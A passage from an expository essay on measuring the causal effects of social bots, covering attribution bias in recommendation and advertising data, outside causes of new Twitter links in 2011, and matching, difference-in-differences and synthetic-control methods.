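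However, a busy news week would have produced the same pattern. General activity is also a weak explanation for the full 32 missing links, because so few targets followed or communicated with a bot. To produce most of the excess, this small group would have had to become much more active, then lose that increase while the bots were still running. Mitter and colleagues were right that the records gave little support to the operators' claim, but the records do not establish that outside events were responsible either.

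### Clicks on recommendations and advertisements

Companies face the same problem when they decide how many sales to credit to a recommendation or an advertisement. They have far more data than anyone had on the Twitter bots, so they can estimate the size of the error.

On Amazon, about 30 per cent of the product page views in one large set of browsing records came from clicks on recommendations. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, asked how many of those views the recommendations had caused. Someone who is shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this a convenience click. In their model,

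clicks = ρ × (V − V′) + σ × V′,

where V is the number of views of the gloves page and V′ is the number of those views by people who might have gone on to the hat without the recommendation. The first term counts causal clicks and the second counts convenience clicks. The aim is to estimate ρ, the causal click rate, but V′ is invisible.

They looked for sudden surges. If visits to the gloves page jump while direct visits to the hat page stay level, interest in hats has presumably not changed, so V′ hasn't either. The second term then stays the same, and ρ is the number of extra clicks divided by the number of extra views. The check on direct visits matters because the cause of a surge can also raise interest in the recommended product. For example, when the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, interest in his older books may well have risen too.

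The records covered 2.1 million users over nine months. More than 4,000 surges passed the check, and they gave a causal click rate of about 3 per cent. If a page normally gets 100 views and 12 recommendation clicks, that rate means the recommendations caused only three of the 12. Across the Amazon data, the causal share was about a quarter, so at least 75 per cent of the visits made through recommendation clicks would probably have happened another way.

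The figure applies to one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought". Products with surges were more popular than average, and e-books were over-represented among them. Requiring steadier direct traffic also favoured recommended products that attracted little interest, which lowered the estimate. The exact fraction therefore may not hold in other settings, and it certainly doesn't apply to Twitter bots. But it gives an idea of how misleading a record can be even when it correctly shows that the user saw the recommendation, clicked on it and then viewed the product.

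Recommendations that overlap with people's existing interests can still influence what they choose. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared how likely people were to watch a title when Netflix had recommended it to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. They attributed 51 per cent of the gap to the first group's existing inclination to watch, and the rest to the recommendations themselves, with 7 per cent coming from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone and 42 per cent from choosing people on whom a recommendation works especially well. These shares depend on a model of viewers' choices, though its predictions of how people switch between titles agreed fairly well with a randomised experiment.

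A bot that chose its introductions well would similarly produce more coincidences and more real effects. No fixed discount on the labels could correct for both.

Measuring the effects of advertising also produces errors in both directions. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, criticise models that credit an advertisement with every purchase after a click. People who search for "ebay shoes" are very likely to buy shoes on eBay whether or not they see an advertisement. The same models often leave out any effect on people who don't click, but Lewis and Reiley had found that online advertisements also raised sales in physical shops. Those sales are like the links that a bot causes without leaving a trace.

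Which error is larger depends on the setting. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared click-based credit with 2,226 results from randomised advertising experiments at Meta. Purchases and other actions within seven days of a click exceeded the true effect by a third on average. But campaigns with more credited actions per dollar generally also had larger real effects (rank correlation 0.89). Gordon and colleagues think clicks are informative on social media because people go there to browse, whereas people who use a search engine often already intend to buy.

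A biased label can therefore still be useful if experiments show how to correct it. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) recommends this for advertisers, who can't afford an experiment for every campaign. But the correction needs many experiments and doesn't always transfer. When Gordon and colleagues predicted the results of travel campaigns from those of other industries, the share of variation they could explain fell by 25 percentage points. Nobody has a comparable set of socialbot experiments to show how bot labels relate to bot effects.

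The alternative is to ignore the labels and compare totals. As *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out, an experiment that withholds advertising from a random group measures the difference in total sales, so it doesn't matter which channel gets the credit for each sale. The same comparison for bots would include follow-backs, chains of introductions and general activity. Ties that would have formed anyway would cancel out on average. This comparison requires a group without a bot over the same days, but in 2011 every group had a bot.

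## Other causes of new links while an experiment runs

An outside cause of new links distorts a before-after comparison only if it grows or shrinks between the two periods. If friends introduce people to each other at the same rate in September and November, those introductions add equally to both months' counts. A constant cause can still confound a comparison of users who met a bot with users who did not.

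The earlier formula for new links in group g on day t had one factor, s(t), for everything that affects all groups at once. A fuller version adds h(g, t) for events that affect only some groups:

links(g, t) = a(g) × s(t) × h(g, t) × b^D(g, t).

When some groups get a bot in the second period and others never do, the growth in the groups with a bot can be divided by the growth in the others. The usual rates a(g) cancel because each set of groups is compared with its own past, and s(t) cancels because both sets are observed over the same days. The result is b multiplied by any difference in how h changed. A simultaneous control group therefore removes shocks that hit everyone, but not those that hit only the targeted users.

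At the start of the ice hockey season in October 2011, Twitter (2011) published a list of players and teams to follow. If an operator had released bots among hockey fans that week and used film fans as the control group, new links caused by the season would have looked like an effect of the bots. If the operator had instead randomly chosen which of many groups of hockey fans received bots, the season would have raised linking about equally in the groups with and without them.

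### News and offline events

News gives people a reason to follow the accounts involved, and it also brings them to the site, where they come across one another. Only the second effect matters much for an experiment like the one in 2011, which counted follows between members of the same target group. On 25 October, three days after the bots arrived, Twitter announced that viewers of the television contest The X Factor would soon be able to vote by private message if they followed the programme's account. Many people probably followed it as a result, but the account was almost certainly outside the target groups.

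Most news events are short, so they can raise or lower the result of a before-after comparison, depending on which period they fall in. Twitter's *Discover* (2011) describes a wave of tweets about the date 11.11.11, which was also the last day of the official bot period. The wave could have added one busy day to the count, but not three busy weeks. Twitter gave no figure for follows in either case.

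An offline event can also affect just one group. If forty members of a target group attend the same conference, they may follow each other that weekend while the other eight groups behave as usual. With only nine groups, one such weekend can noticeably change the average.

### Product changes

A change to the platform can increase linking for months. Companies can measure the effect with their own randomised tests, but outsiders have to rely on records that happen to span the launch date.

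Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, used friendship records from Facebook's New Orleans network to study the launch of People You May Know on 26 March 2008. They fitted one curve to the daily counts of new friendships before the launch and another to the counts after it, and took the gap between the curves on launch day as the effect. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the launch. Users had been adding about 314 friendships a day. Depending on the model, the launch added 201 to 356 more a day, a rise of 64 to 113 per cent.

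The new friendships also completed more triangles, meaning sets of three people who are all friends with each other. Each new friendship completed about six triangles on average before the launch and nearly ten after it. When Malik and Pfeffer tested other dates as the supposed launch, they found a break in this ratio only for dates from two days before the real launch to four days after it.

Who to Follow, Twitter's equivalent, had a smaller effect. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before its launch on 30 July 2010 with the four weeks after its week-long rollout. New links rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, an increase of 22 per cent on the unrounded figures. The rate of gaining new followers rose by about 50 per cent for accounts with more than 100,000 followers and about 15 per cent for accounts with few.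 A product change that reaches everyone can therefore affect groups unequally, and comparison with a control group fully removes its effect only if the group's members resemble the targets.

Both of these studies are before-after comparisons, like the 2011 bot experiment, but they are more convincing because they have enough links per day to show when the change began. In the 2011 experiment, the bots' targets formed about 5.5 links a day before the bots arrived. Even if links arrived independently, that count would typically vary by 2.3 from day to day, which is more than the entire rise of 2.1, so a sharp break on 22 October would not have been visible in the daily figures.

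The effect of launching a recommender may also fade. Malik and Pfeffer cite an analysis by Zignani and colleagues in which 60 per cent of the extra Facebook friendships were between people who could have linked more than six months earlier. Once a recommender has connected such pairs, it may produce fewer new links. Su and colleagues caution that some of the links they attribute to Who to Follow would have formed later without it.

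Researchers may not know that a product has changed. In a set of Netflix ratings, Malik and Pfeffer found that the average score jumped by about 0.12 stars around 12 March 2004. They found no public record of a change on that date, and Netflix did not respond when they asked.

### What changed on Twitter in autumn 2011

Twitter changed several things between 19 September 2011, when the operators began counting, and the end of the official bot period on 11 November. Each change may have caused part of the 43 per cent rise, but nobody has shown that any of them affected links between the targets.

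The best-known change came on 12 October, when Apple released iOS 5 with Twitter built in. Users could log in once and then tweet from the phone's own apps. They could also add Twitter usernames to their contacts, according to International Business Times' *With iOS 5, Can Twitter Topple Facebook?*. This might have helped people find acquaintances. Twitter's chief executive said that sign-ups through Apple devices had tripled, The Next Web's *Dick Costolo* (2011) reports. In December the company said total sign-ups had risen 25 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's monthly signups are up 25%*.

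These figures are for new accounts. The operators were watching a fixed set of 2,700 users, so someone who joined Twitter because of iOS 5 could not add to their count. The release could have affected the result only by making existing users more active or easier to find.

It also arrived ten days before the bots, so it would have raised the end of the baseline too. If iOS 5 multiplied linking by k, the ratio between the two periods would be

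k ÷ [(23 + 10k) / 33].

For this to equal the observed 1.39, k would have to be about 1.67, meaning that iOS 5 raised linking among the targets by two thirds, about three times the effect of Who to Follow. The operators could test this with their records. If iOS 5 had that effect, about 76 of the 181 baseline links should have formed in the ten days from 12 October, compared with about 55 if the links were spread evenly.

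The second possible cause is the Activity tab, a page that listed the latest follows, retweets and favourites by the people a user followed. Twitter's *Show me more* called it a "rich new source of discovery". A user who saw there that a friend had just followed someone might do the same. The tab could also amplify the bots' effect. If a bot persuaded A to follow B, the tab would show that follow to A's followers.

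Twitter announced the tab in August, but Firstpost's *Do you have the new Twitter tabs on your account yet?* reports that users began to see it only about two months later, and that only some users had it. The rollout finished on 14 November, according to *Twitter opens window into user activities* (2011), so more targets probably had the tab during the bot period than before it. A staggered release complicates an experiment because the treated users may happen to get the feature earlier than the control group. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely if there are many users and the platform doesn't release the feature by community.

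Neither iOS 5 nor the Activity tab easily explains why linking fell back after 11 November, when iOS 5 was still in use and nearly everyone had the tab. A lasting product change should have kept the rate up, unless its novelty wore off within weeks. The evidence is thin, though, because the targets formed only 63 links during that period.

Other changes are less likely causes. Twitter's *Share a photo via text message* (2011) dates the start of photo sharing by text message to 21 September, so the feature was available for almost the whole baseline. The redesign announced in Twitter's *Let's Fly* (2011) came on 8 December, after the follow data had ended.

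### The platform's own suggestions

Even without a product launch, a recommender creates ties every day. Gupta, Goel and colleagues report in *WTF* that Who to Follow creates millions of connections a day, based on common connections and shared interests. A steady flow of suggestions affects both periods of a before-after comparison equally. It is a bigger problem for preceding-contact labels, because a link that began with a suggestion may be labeled as a bot's or as having no visible predecessor.

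The flow soon changes, because every new link changes whom the system suggests next. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) simulated this process. In the model, new members first connect with strangers and then with friends of friends, and a recommender can add further links. Running the simulation with and without the recommender supplies the counterfactual that a real platform lacks. Recommended links became paths through which people later met on their own, so the recommender kept affecting the network after the researchers turned it off.

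A simulation can't show how large this effect is on Twitter. But it does give a reason not to use the weeks after the bots are removed as a second control period, since those weeks would still contain links that grew out of the bots' earlier activity. Researchers who want organic links face the same difficulty with old data. *Personalized Degrees* deals with it by splitting its Facebook records at the launch of People You May Know and treating only the earlier friendships as likely to be organic.

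### Reciprocity

Some links form in response to other links, most simply through reciprocity, the tendency to return a tie. *Modeling the evolution of continuously-observed networks* (Opsahl and Hogan, 2011) examined private messages between 1,899 members of a site for Californian students in 2004. For each message, the study compared the actual recipient with five other members picked at random. The odds of writing to someone were about 33 times as high if that person had already written to the sender, after controlling for popularity, mutual contacts, similarity and earlier messages in the same direction.

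People are more likely to answer a message than to return a follow, so the effect on Twitter should be smaller. Su and colleagues found that before Who to Follow launched, 38 per cent of new Twitter links were part of a mutual pair. If r is the chance that a first follow is returned, each first follow produces 1 + r links on average, of which 2r belong to mutual pairs. Setting 2r/(1 + r) equal to 0.38 gives r ≈ 0.23, so anything that causes 100 first follows will produce about 123 links.

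Reciprocity doesn't bias a before-after comparison if people return follows at a constant rate, but it magnifies any other change in the number of new follows. A follow-back can also come in a later period than the follow that prompted it. On the student site, 97 per cent of returned ties were returned within three weeks. If returns on Twitter take nearly as long, some follow-backs in the bot period were responses to follows from the baseline, and a count that stops on the bots' last day misses some of the returns they caused.

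### Triadic closure

Triadic closure is the tendency of two people with a mutual contact to link to each other. It is common on Twitter, where 72 per cent of new links completed a triangle before the platform introduced Who to Follow and 75 per cent did afterwards. Some of these triangles would have closed by coincidence.

The best evidence on how an induced tie might lead to others comes from outside social media. In *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) helped assign new students at a Danish university at random to social groups of about seven. They used phone records and Bluetooth signals to see which students were in close contact the following semester. Sharing a group raised the chance of a link between two students by 32 percentage points, from a base of about 8 per cent.

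To find out how those links arose, Einsiedler and colleagues fitted a model in which a link can form directly between two students or as one side of a triangle among three. Almost the whole effect came through triangles. When three students shared a group, the chance that all of them became linked through a triangle rose by about 11 percentage points. Two students in a group of seven can form a triangle with any of the other five, so if each triangle has an 11 per cent chance of forming, the chance that at least one links the pair is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44 per cent.

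A model that treats every pair separately would miss this. In simulations based on the same data, the pairwise model produced 130 links and about 10 triangles, while the model with closure produced 133 links and about 52 triangles. An experimenter who counts only links could get the total right and still misunderstand how the network changed.

The study's estimate for direct links was slightly negative but very imprecise, so a modest direct effect remains possible. Its model also treats a triangle as a single event, without recording which side formed first. For example, three students who go on the same trip may all become friends at once, without one friendship causing the others.

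Closure also has a stronger effect on some sites than on others. Opsahl and Hogan found that each mutual contact raised the odds of a message by 43 per cent when they looked at closure alone, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for the other causes. The site they studied didn't show members their mutual contacts. Facebook does, and Mitter and colleagues cite a study there in which users accepted 37 per cent of friend requests from bots overall and up to 80 per cent when they shared friends with the bot. Part of that difference may be selection, since a bot gains mutual friends fastest in circles where people accept everyone.

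Chains of ties that began with the bots may explain some of the 2011 rise, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. If each link leads on average to m more, one induced link produces 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), links in total. For the 13 links with a bot label to account for the excess of about 45, m would have to be 0.71. Reciprocity supplies about 0.23, so closure would have to supply about twice that, all within three weeks. Chains that strong should also have followed the 19 bot-labelled links of the next 12 days, but the total fell in that period.

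### Shared interests and bursts of activity

People also link because they are alike. On the student site, members wrote more to people from their own school and to people close to them in age and year of study. Traits like these hardly change in eight weeks, so they don't bias a before-after comparison unless an event revives a shared interest, as a new season does for hockey fans. They do bias a comparison between users a bot chose and users it didn't. Matching can correct for this only where researchers can observe the relevant traits.

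Users' activity changes faster than their interests. In October 2011, Twitter's chief executive said that more than half of the site's 100 million users logged in every day, up from 30 per cent in January (VentureBeat, *iOS 5 social integration spurs three times as many Twitter signups*). If that growth was steady, the share of users logging in daily rose by about 2 percentage points between the middle of the baseline and the middle of the bot period. If links rise in proportion to log-ins, this trend would add about 4 per cent to new links, a tenth of the increase that needs explaining.

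The mix of weekdays and weekends matters even less. The baseline contained slightly more weekdays than the bot period, but if people made a fifth fewer links at weekends, the difference would change the comparison by only 1 per cent.

Selection can create a larger distortion. An operator who picks users because they tweeted a lot last week will catch many of them in an unusually busy week. Their activity will tend to fall with or without a bot, which makes the bot look less effective than it is. Activity in a control group drawn from the same pool at the same time falls by the same amount, so comparing the two groups removes the distortion.

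If being contacted by the bot itself sets off a burst of new links, comparing with a control group that gets no contact can't remove that burst. The burst is a real effect of running the bot, but it provides little evidence about whether introductions work. A placebo arm, in which a similar account writes to users without introducing anyone, would separate the effect of the introductions from the effect of being contacted.

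### Other bots

Other operators' bots are usually active on a platform while an experiment runs. Communications of the ACM cites a 2009 estimate that bots wrote 24 per cent of all tweets. In a later experiment, 120 research bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users in 30 days, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Advanced Socialbots Have Infiltrated Twitter* (2014). They averaged about 42 follows each, not far below the 62 that each of the 2011 bots attracted. Another operator's bots could therefore produce contact on the same scale without the experimenters knowing.

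Bots that are always present affect both periods alike, while a new campaign or a mass suspension affects them differently but would usually affect a simultaneous control group too. It is harder to separate out the effect of an account that reacts to the experiment, like the one a rival team created in the earlier contest to warn targets about @JamesMTitus. Such an account appears wherever the bot does, so even with random assignment, the bot's measured effect includes the account's.

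### Changes in how data are collected

An apparent change in linking can also come from how links are recorded. Su and colleagues reconstructed the links of 2010 from a snapshot taken a year later, which omitted any link that users had since deleted. Older links have had more time to disappear, so this method makes earlier periods seem to have fewer new links. If users drop 1 per cent of their new links each week, a period four weeks before the snapshot will seem to have about 4 per cent fewer than it had. Frequent snapshots reduce the error, provided their timing stays the same throughout.

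Crawled data can have larger gaps. In the New Orleans records, Malik and Pfeffer found that 41 per cent of the rows had no date and 47 per cent were duplicates. The number of location-tagged tweets in their own collection also dropped suddenly on 18 September 2014, the day Twitter updated its iPhone profiles.

A fault that affects every user equally cancels out in a comparison with a control group. But researchers tend to watch the treated users more closely, and if they check those users every hour and the control group once a day, they will record more short-lived links among the treated. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the difference in checking begins after users are assigned to groups.

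### Which control handles which factor

| Factor | Comparison it distorts | Control that handles it |
|---|---|---|
| News or a product change that reaches everyone | Before-after | Control group over the same days |
| Event within one target group | Any comparison of a few groups | Many groups, assigned at random |
| Gradual product rollout | Before-after, and groups that get the feature at different times | Random assignment of many users from one pool |
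| The platform's usual suggestions | Preceding-contact labels | Total links in randomised groups |
| Reciprocity and triadic closure | Labels, and counts that stop too early | Total links in groups randomised as a whole, counted for some weeks afterwards |
| Shared interests | Contacted against uncontacted users | Random assignment |
| Targets picked in a busy week | Before-after | Control group from the same pool |
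| Activity set off by any new contact | Bot against no contact, if the question is about introductions | Placebo arm |
| Other bots, unrelated to the experiment | Before-after | Control group over the same days |
| Accounts that react to the bot | Bot against no bot | None of these; log such accounts and report them |
| Change in data collection | Before-after, or treated against control if it affects only one | The same collection schedule for every group |

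## Untreated comparison groups and matching

In 2011 every target group had a bot, but millions of other Twitter users did not. Recording new follows in similar groups without bots over the same eight weeks would have given a rough idea of what the targets would have done without the bots. Researchers often rely on such comparisons when nobody randomised the treatment, for example when they study a bot that someone else ran. It is hard to find untreated users who behave as the treated users would have without the treatment.

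### Building a matched group

Matching starts with a list of traits that could affect both who meets the bot and who forms ties, such as account age, how often a user posts and how many people they usually follow in a week. Researchers should measure these traits before the bot arrives, because the bot may change them. If a bot makes its targets post more, matching on posts during the experiment would pair them with people who already posted more than they did, which could hide part of the bot's effect on ties.

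The next step is to find untreated users with similar values. Exact matches soon run out, since twenty yes-or-no traits have more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore usually estimate a propensity score,

e(X) = P(treated | X),

which is the probability that someone with traits X gets the treatment. They then pair each treated user with an untreated user who has a similar score. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that if comparing people with identical traits would remove the confounding, comparing people with identical scores would too.

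The 2011 experiment counted links within groups, so we would need to match whole groups. A target group of 300 accounts that formed 20 links in 33 days would be matched with an untreated group of 300, collected the same way, that also formed about 20. The two groups' link rates should also have been rising or falling at a similar pace.

Some treated users have no similar untreated users to compare them with. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested matching on 15 Facebook campaigns and dropped users whose estimated chance of seeing the advertisement was below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. Dropping these users makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to the users who remain.

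Researchers then check balance, usually by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages on each trait by the trait's standard deviation. Gordon and colleagues cite a guideline that the result should not exceed 0.25. In one campaign, matching on a set of basic Facebook variables reduced the differences in those variables from as much as 0.4 to below 0.1. But the groups still differed by almost one standard deviation on some measures not used in the match.

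The last step is to compare outcomes. The difference equals the treatment's effect only if, among people with the same measured traits, whether someone met the bot is unrelated to what they would have done with or without it. Researchers cannot confirm this assumption, called unconfoundedness, from the data.

### Difference-in-differences

Matched groups may still start at different levels. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing changes:

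effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before),

where T is the average outcome in the treated groups and C is the average in the untreated groups. A constant gap between the two cancels out. The method instead assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | treated] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | untreated].

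If the assumption fails, the estimate equals the true effect plus the difference between the two trends.

Suppose someone had also followed nine matched groups without bots in 2011, and their new links had risen from 5.5 to 7.0 a day. The figures for these matched groups are invented, but those for the groups with bots come from Mitter and colleagues.

| New links a day, nine groups together | Before | After | Change |
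|---|---|---|---|
| With bots (actual) | 5.49 | 7.62 | 2.13 |
| Without bots (hypothetical) | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Estimated effect of the bots | | | 0.63 |

The estimated effect would fall from 2.13 to 0.63 links a day, or from about 45 links over the 21 days to about 13.

Even with a perfect match, the estimate would be very imprecise. If links arrive independently, the variance of a daily rate is roughly the number of links divided by the square of the number of days. Adding the variances of the four rates gives a standard error of about 1.0, so the 95 per cent interval around 0.63 runs from about −1.4 to 2.6. That interval includes both no effect and the whole observed rise. With a huge untreated group, it would still run from about −0.8 to 2.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of links among the targets.

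The starting level also matters. Suppose the untreated groups had started at half the level and grown by the same 27 per cent, from 2.75 to 3.5 links a day. Subtracting their change gives an effect of 1.38 links a day, while assuming equal percentage growth again gives 0.63. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right. The two assumptions give the same answer if the treated and untreated groups start at the same level, which is a good reason to match on past link rates before using difference-in-differences.

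### Synthetic control

When no single untreated group resembles the treated one, researchers can combine several. Synthetic control chooses weights w(j), none negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the untreated groups follows the treated group's past as closely as possible. The estimated effect on day t after launch is then

Y(treated, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t).

This method works best with a long, smooth history. The 2011 groups averaged 0.61 new links per group per day, so a typical group would have gained none on more than half of its days. Weights fitted to such a series would mostly reproduce chance fluctuations, which would not continue after launch. The method is better suited to whole cities or large communities, where daily totals are in the hundreds.

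### Why similar users may not be comparable

Bots and their operators tend to choose responsive people. An AI agent might keep talking to users whose replies sound friendly and drop the rest. A researcher who has only account ages and posting rates can't match on that friendliness. As with the intention-to-treat effect, it is safer to include in the treated group everyone the operator assigned to the bot, whether or not they engaged with it.

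Shared traits cause a related problem. People who follow a bot that posts about astronomy probably like astronomy, and may discover each other through that interest without the bot's help. This tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why homophily is so hard to separate from influence. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may be copying Joey, or they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills.

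In their argument, Joey's past behaviour gives some information about Joey's traits. Because similar people become friends, those traits give information about Ian's. Ian's traits affect what Ian does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence at all. To separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions, a researcher must observe the traits that affect either the behaviour or the choice of friends. Collecting more data on other traits does not help.

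Homophily can be large even in traits that researchers observe. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) studied how a mobile application spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one friend who had adopted the application were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users without such a friend. Matching the comparison users on 46 traits, including what they read online and which phones they used, reduced the ratio to about three.

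Aral and colleagues attributed at most half of the adoptions among people with an adopter friend to influence. They call this an upper bound because friends may be alike in ways the data do not record, which is also Shalizi and Thomas's main criticism. The bound holds only if the unrecorded traits make friends behave more alike, which is plausible for an application but less certain for bots. An operator who targets people with few connections may pick users who form few new ties anyway, and a matched comparison that does not account for this would understate the bot's effect.

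Matching can also give misleading results when targets are picked in an unusual week. In studies of job training, economists call this problem the Ashenfelter dip. People often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and their earnings partly recover with or without it. Matching on recent behaviour can itself create this problem. Suppose target groups usually form 0.9 links a day and the available untreated groups usually form 0.5. A researcher who pairs groups that both formed 0.7 last month will mostly pair target groups in a slow month with untreated groups in a busy one. When both return to normal, the targets rise by 0.2 and the untreated groups fall by 0.2, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 0.4 even without a bot.

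The 33-day baseline in 2011 was short enough for chance variation to matter. A group with about 20 links would vary by about 4.5 links, more than a fifth, from chance alone. A longer baseline and drawing the untreated groups from the same pool as the targets would each help.

### Matching against randomised results

The best way to judge matching is to use it where an experiment has already measured the effect. LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job-training programme that had a randomised control group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how he replaced that group with people from national surveys. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two main survey samples had earned $14,000 and $19,000. The experiment showed that training raised men's later earnings by $886, but the survey comparisons gave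 widely varying estimates, many large and negative.

In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba came close to the experimental result for a subset of the men by keeping only the survey members who resembled the trainees. But when Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data, the comparisons generally failed a simple check because they showed an "effect" on earnings from before the training. Modern methods gave similar estimates once the groups overlapped, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they can all miss the same trait.

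The test closest to the study of bots was done on Facebook. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) used an experiment that hid friends' posts of particular web links from a small random share of users. Seeing a friend share a link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it themselves. When Eckles and Bakshy replaced the randomised control group with other users who had not seen the link, the estimate rose to 28.5 times.

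Adjusting for age and gender reduced the ratio only to about 22. Adding one measure of past behaviour, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, reduced it to 8.9. With more than 3,700 traits, most of them counts of past sharing from other websites, the ratio was 7.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from the experimental result. For websites that few people had shared before, however, every estimate remained biased. Records of similar past behaviour were far more useful than demographics, but they may not exist when people respond to a new kind of AI account.

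Advertising has proved harder. For each of the 15 campaigns, Gordon and colleagues compared eligible users who saw the advertisements with eligible users who did not. The table shows how much the results varied across three of the campaigns. Its percentages are increases in purchases among people who saw the advertisements.

| Test | Randomised result | No adjustment | Matched or adjusted on all traits |
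|---|---|---|---|
| Eckles and Bakshy, ratio of sharing rates | 6.8 | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| Gordon and colleagues, campaign 4 | 73% | 316% | 95% |
| Gordon and colleagues, campaign 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,710% |
| Gordon and colleagues, campaign 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −13% |

Measured traits were well balanced after matching in all 15 campaigns, but in half of the campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Good balance on measured traits therefore did not guarantee a good estimate. Results also varied by method, ranging from 37 to 100 per cent for campaign 4 across five methods that used the same full set of traits. One of them gave 74 per cent, which was almost exactly right, but nobody would have known to choose it without the experiment.

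Campaign 9 reached only 6.6 per cent of its eligible users. Gordon and colleagues suspect this gave Facebook's system a lot of room to pick the people most likely to buy. A bot that contacts a few promising users out of a large pool could create the same problem.

More data did not solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 traits per user. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median estimated increase from advertising was 5 per cent in the experiments and 64 per cent with matching. Double machine learning, a newer method, predicts both who will see an advertisement and who will buy, then looks for a relationship in what those predictions leave unexplained. Its median estimate was 24 per cent.

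Gordon and colleagues blame the errors more on the data than on the methods, because platforms do not usually keep the details of the auctions that determine who sees which advertisement. The errors were smaller when people rarely bought without the advertisement, and when campaigns targeted new customers rather than people who had already shown interest. By analogy, matching should work better for a bot that introduces strangers than for one that recommends people who were already likely to meet.

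The latest test gave mixed results. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) used two similar samples of Windows computers from December 2022. Microsoft switched on a new feature for a random 2.6 per cent of the first sample. In the second, users of 4.5 per cent of the computers had turned it on themselves. With careful adjustment, the second sample reproduced the experimental effect on a general measure of performance. For the outcome that the feature targeted, the second sample gave a fall of 54 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the experiment.

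The recorded traits explained almost none of the variation in that second outcome, a warning sign that was visible without an experiment. Young and Dillon also found that if they didn't tune their machine-learning models to the data, the estimates could be as biased as an unadjusted comparison.

### When a matched group is good enough

An estimate of 7.4 instead of 6.8 is accurate enough to show that seeing a friend's post has a large effect on sharing. But the error in that Facebook study was about 10 per cent even after matching on thousands of traits. An error of that size would be too large to measure the hypothetical bot effect, where the targets' link rate was 9 per cent higher than expected from the untreated groups' growth. Matching is therefore most useful for detecting large effects or ruling them out.

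Matching requires a long record of the outcome, knowledge of how the treated users were chosen, and plenty of untreated users who could just as well have been chosen. Bot operators have an advantage over advertisers because they can write down their own targeting rule. If a bot looks for people who use certain keywords but has time to contact only half of them, the other half may be a good comparison group. But the operator could just as easily choose at random whom to contact. Matching is less promising for measuring effects on beliefs, since platforms rarely have a record of what users believed before they encountered the bot.

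The simplest check for a bad match is to look for an effect on something the AI could not have changed, as with the trainees' earlier earnings. For a bot, the safest choice is a past outcome not used in the matching, such as links formed two months before launch. An outcome from after launch can also work if it responds to the suspected outside cause but not to the bot. For example, if a conference may have increased linking within a target group, researchers can check whether members also linked more to attendees outside the group whom the bot never mentioned.

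A similar check uses a person who should have had no influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Elwert and Christakis that compared the apparent influence of two contacts. The study assumed that both were equally similar to the person studied, but that the second had no influence. Under those assumptions, any apparent influence from the second contact must come from similarity, so only the amount by which the first contact's apparent influence exceeds the second's counts as evidence of real influence.

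Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to explain their result. When Gordon and colleagues simulated such traits, a weak one was enough to correct the estimate for campaign 4, but correcting the estimate for campaign 9 took one with roughly five to ten times the explanatory power of all their data. This check usually tests only whether a missing trait could reduce the effect to zero. Young and Dillon's estimate of 54 per cent passed that test easily, even though it was 11 percentage points too high. They recommend also testing against other important values, such as the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the treatment.

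A placebo date tests the parallel-trends assumption. The researcher pretends that the bots arrived halfway through the baseline and repeats the analysis using only the days before the real launch. Any clear effect must be false. The researcher has to leave the second half of the baseline out of the matching, because matching on those days would itself make the groups look alike then.

Passing this test means little when the data are sparse. With nine treated and nine untreated groups forming 5.5 links a day, splitting the 33-day baseline in half would give a margin of error of about 2.3 links a day. The test could miss a difference in trends as large as the entire 2011 rise.

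## Randomly assigning users to AI accounts

If researchers randomly choose which users an AI account contacts, the users not chosen form the comparison group, so there is no need to search for similar users afterwards. Several teams have run such experiments on Twitter and Reddit. The conclusions each experiment can support depend on what the comparison group received, which might be no contact or contact from a different kind of account.

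### News recommendations from GPT-2 bots

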